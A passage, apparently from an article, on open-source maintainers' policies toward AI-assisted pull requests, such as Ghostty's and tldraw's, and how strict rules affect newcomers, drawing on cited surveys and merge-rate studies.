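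**Limits on submissions** restrict the number, size or subject of changes. By early 2026, Ghostty accepted AI-assisted pull requests only for issues that its maintainers had already agreed to address. One of the main reasons for rejecting pull requests is that maintainers don't want the change, and this rule prevents many such pull requests before anyone writes the code. It doesn't improve the code, and maintainers still have to read the issues.

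Under a **required evidence** policy, contributors must show that a change works or that a person has checked it. Ghostty also required human testing of AI-assisted changes. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, requires human review, as does guidance from the security organisation OWASP. Evidence is useful only if it is hard to fake, and an agent can write a confident description and a set of passing tests in seconds. A thoughtful answer to a maintainer's question may be better evidence of human understanding, though agents can write plausible answers too.

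**Refusing outside contributions** removes the burden most completely. After a rise in AI-generated pull requests, the maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool with public code, announced in January 2026 that they would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. They described the policy as temporary. Because the rule applies no matter how contributors wrote their code, it works even when they hide their use of AI, but it also turns away people who don't use AI.

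### The cost to newcomers

The case for strict rules is strongest when judged by how much code a project would lose. Research by Pinto and colleagues from before coding agents, also cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that casual contributors were 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the commits. A project that shuts them out may therefore lose very little code now but many of the people who might have become maintainers later.

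Even an ordinary rejection can drive people away. In a survey by Steinmacher and colleagues, about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. Newcomers may already find it harder to get changes accepted. Based on 294 repositories, Afroz and colleagues estimate that AI-generated contributions have lowered the merge rate for one-time contributors by 18%. Maintainers may have become stricter with everyone they don't know, or the average submission may have become worse.

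Rules that depend on a contributor's reputation are especially hard on newcomers, who don't have one yet. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said they cared more about how a newcomer took part in the current review than about their profile. A project could apply this by asking newcomers to discuss a problem before sending code, and then reviewing one small change from each. This takes maintainers more time than closing every outside pull request, but it gives careful newcomers a chance to contribute.

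Keeping the project open also takes mentoring time, and AI can make that time less worthwhile. A maintainer who spends an hour explaining a mistake may be teaching a future colleague, or someone who pastes the explanation into an agent and never returns. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 62% of respondents said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before. To check whether its rules are too strict, a project could count how many first-time contributors submit a second change within a year and compare that with the number before the rules took effect.
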